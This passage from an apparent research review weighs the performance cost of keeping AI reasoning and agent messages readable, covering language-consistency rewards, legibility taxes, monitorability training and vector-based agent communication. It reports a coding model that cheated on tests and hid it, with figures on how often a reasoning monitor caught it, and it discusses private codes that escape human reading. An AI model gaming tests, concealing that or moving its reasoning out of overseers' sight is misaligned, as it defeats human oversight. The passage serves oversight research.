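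Real models have less freedom than this, because they use the reasoning they write. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different problem, its original answer became much less probable. A model that is good at maths might therefore need reasoning that people would find strange. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing the illegible passages from reasoning models' text considerably harmed performance. But those models had already learned to rely on the passages, so the result leaves open whether they could have learned to do without them.

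How much a given limit on drift would reduce performance is an empirical question. Sullivan and Koller say that a model may need very little drift to do well enough on some tasks.

### When the reader is another agent

The argument about lost task performance is different for a single model than for a receiver in the translation game. A single model can see the question while it answers, so in principle it can ignore its own reasoning, whereas the receiver has only the message.

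Suppose two observations call for different actions. If the sender ever uses the same message for both, the receiver will sometimes choose the wrong action, so a pair that performs the task perfectly must avoid this. Because people use the same message for both at least occasionally, the sender in a perfect pair must give zero probability to a message that people would send for one of the observations. Its drift is then infinite in the messages alone, whatever the receiver does with them.

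For two agents, then, the theorem does concern the text that passes between them. But the change it requires may be harmless, because the sender has to be less vague than people are but can still use English. "Mike has a hat" is true of both pictures, so a perfect sender can't use it for both. It can send a more specific English caption instead, as people did when they could see both pictures.

Keeping to English lowers task performance when the usual wording leaves out something the receiver needs, such as the word "American" in the caption about the football player. A sender that imitated English captions perfectly would leave the receiver to guess the sport. Adding that word would fix this if the length cap left room for it.

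The receiver can also drift on its own, for example by learning to interpret "goal" as meaning a camera. Sullivan and Koller's definition would cover this change if researchers applied it to messages and actions together, because the receiver would be acting differently on the same English. A study of how a language constraint affects task performance between agents would need to report both messages and actions, since the constraint may seem to leave performance unchanged only because the receiver has adapted instead of the sender.

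### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero became very good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning to train on, then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

R_language = number of words in the target language / number of words

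A solution of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language earns 0.95. DeepSeek simply added this to the other rewards.

To measure how the language-consistency reward affected performance, DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from R1's outputs and trained it with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward. Adding the reward kept its language consistent, with comparable performance in maths and slightly worse performance in coding. DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the text more readable.

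Sullivan and Koller cite this result as support for their theorem, but the support is weak because the loss was slight and appeared on only one of the two benchmarks. They also doubt whether mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it too. The reward does not depend on what the words mean, so a model that swapped "dog" and "table" would still earn the full reward.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger loss in performance. They blocked every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solved Chinese versions of 500 maths problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some of the language switches they observed had an obvious use. For example, the English "undefined" is a single token and unambiguous in mathematics, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can mean other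 things.

However, the same block improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model tended to switch into English even where its Chinese reasoning was better. The block also came after training, so the model had no chance to adapt. The loss on the 500 problems might have been smaller if the model had trained in Chinese throughout.

In the same study, R1 mixed languages more often than R1-Zero, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. With Chinese prompts, R1 switched languages in 27% of the problems, compared with 11% for R1-Zero. The researchers suspect this is because they always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling.

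Other estimates range from nothing to most of a model's ability:

- *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on just 100 examples so that it would reason in a requested language. It complied 99.6% of the time, up from 29.1%, but its accuracy on a maths competition fell from 18.6% to 4.6%. With 250 examples, accuracy was 8.0%.
- The French company Mistral made its reasoning model think in the user's language. According to *Magistral* (2025), it scored 4.3 to 9.9% lower on translated versions of the same competition than on the English one, a difference of one to three questions. The developers think the language constraint may be the reason, but the model may also just be better at maths in English.
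- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero. A consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

Performance dropped most when a model had to reason in a language it rarely used, after very little training to do so. This result has little bearing on agents that start out using English and are meant to keep using it.

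### What it costs to be followed by a weaker reader

Whether a particular reader can follow the text is closer to what matters when agents communicate. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. The larger model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a difference they called a legibility tax.

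The tax was larger in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, where a 7-billion-parameter Llama model solved 57.0% of problems after training for correctness and only 22.3% when it also had to convince a checker. But when a second model rewrote the solutions of the correct one, the result was 56.9%. Nearly the whole tax disappeared once the same text no longer had to do both jobs. (The model that paid the tax also had no room to think before writing its solution, which the researchers say may be another reason for its low score.)

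Training rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer and getting the checker to accept the solution, so the readable solution may not describe how the solver reached that answer. Similarly, if two agents used a private code and a third model translated it, people would have to trust the translation.

Jiao and colleagues measured how well a frozen copy of the starting model could predict each token of the trained model's reasoning. Better predictions mean the reasoning is closer to what the copy would have written.

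| Training | Problems solved alone, in up to four attempts | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 200 steps | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| The same, stopped at 120 steps | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| With a strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training, 120 steps | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The KL penalty made the reasoning no more predictable than stopping early did, and the model solved fewer problems. Tandem training, in which the frozen copy writes some of the words, made the reasoning nearly as predictable and lowered the score by less than a point. That difference is well within the standard errors, so tandem training may not have lowered the score. It took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8.

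How much task performance suffers therefore depends a good deal on how researchers impose the constraint. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, including the ones that improve it. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that some of the gains from reinforcement learning come from the places where a model departs furthest from its starting point. If a partner has to continue the text, departures reduce reward only when they make that harder.

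### Constraining the reading instead of the words

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader better predict what the model will do. The model writes several solutions to each question. The reasoning in each solution gets a higher reward if it makes that solution's output more probable than the reasoning in the other solutions would.

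A private code could satisfy this reward, since any consistent code makes outputs predictable to a reader who knows it. So Anwar and colleagues also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. They point out that a limit on the outputs alone would leave the model free to change what its reasoning means. Their penalty restricts how the model acts on its reasoning but lets the reasoning itself change, much as freezing the receiver does.

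Researchers first rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for reasoning briefly. On a set of hard science questions, this lowered its score for complete and understandable reasoning, as judged by a language model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. Accuracy on two other benchmarks stayed the same or improved.

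A second experiment started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it. After training, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, and seldom raised a false alarm. The model also wrote more programs that really worked than under any other training method in the comparison. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%), but it raised false alarms on a fifth of the programs that didn't cheat, and far fewer programs worked.

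In this case, a constraint on meaning improved both legibility and performance. However, both models had started from a damaged state, and the readers were other models, not people.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Some researchers would rather give up language between agents altogether. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) argues that natural language fundamentally limits what agents can tell each other. In the study, agents that exchanged internal vectors instead of words explored more and succeeded more often. Messages of only eight vectors still performed well and cut communication time by a factor of up to 24.

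The higher success rate doesn't necessarily measure what agents lose by using English. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on maths and science questions, replacing the vectors with other messages just before they reached the receiver. This let them distinguish the effect of getting any message from the effect of its content, and check whether a second agent had added anything. They concluded that overall accuracy can't be used to separate these effects. If a receiver does better merely because it has extra input, its score doesn't measure what English would have failed to convey.
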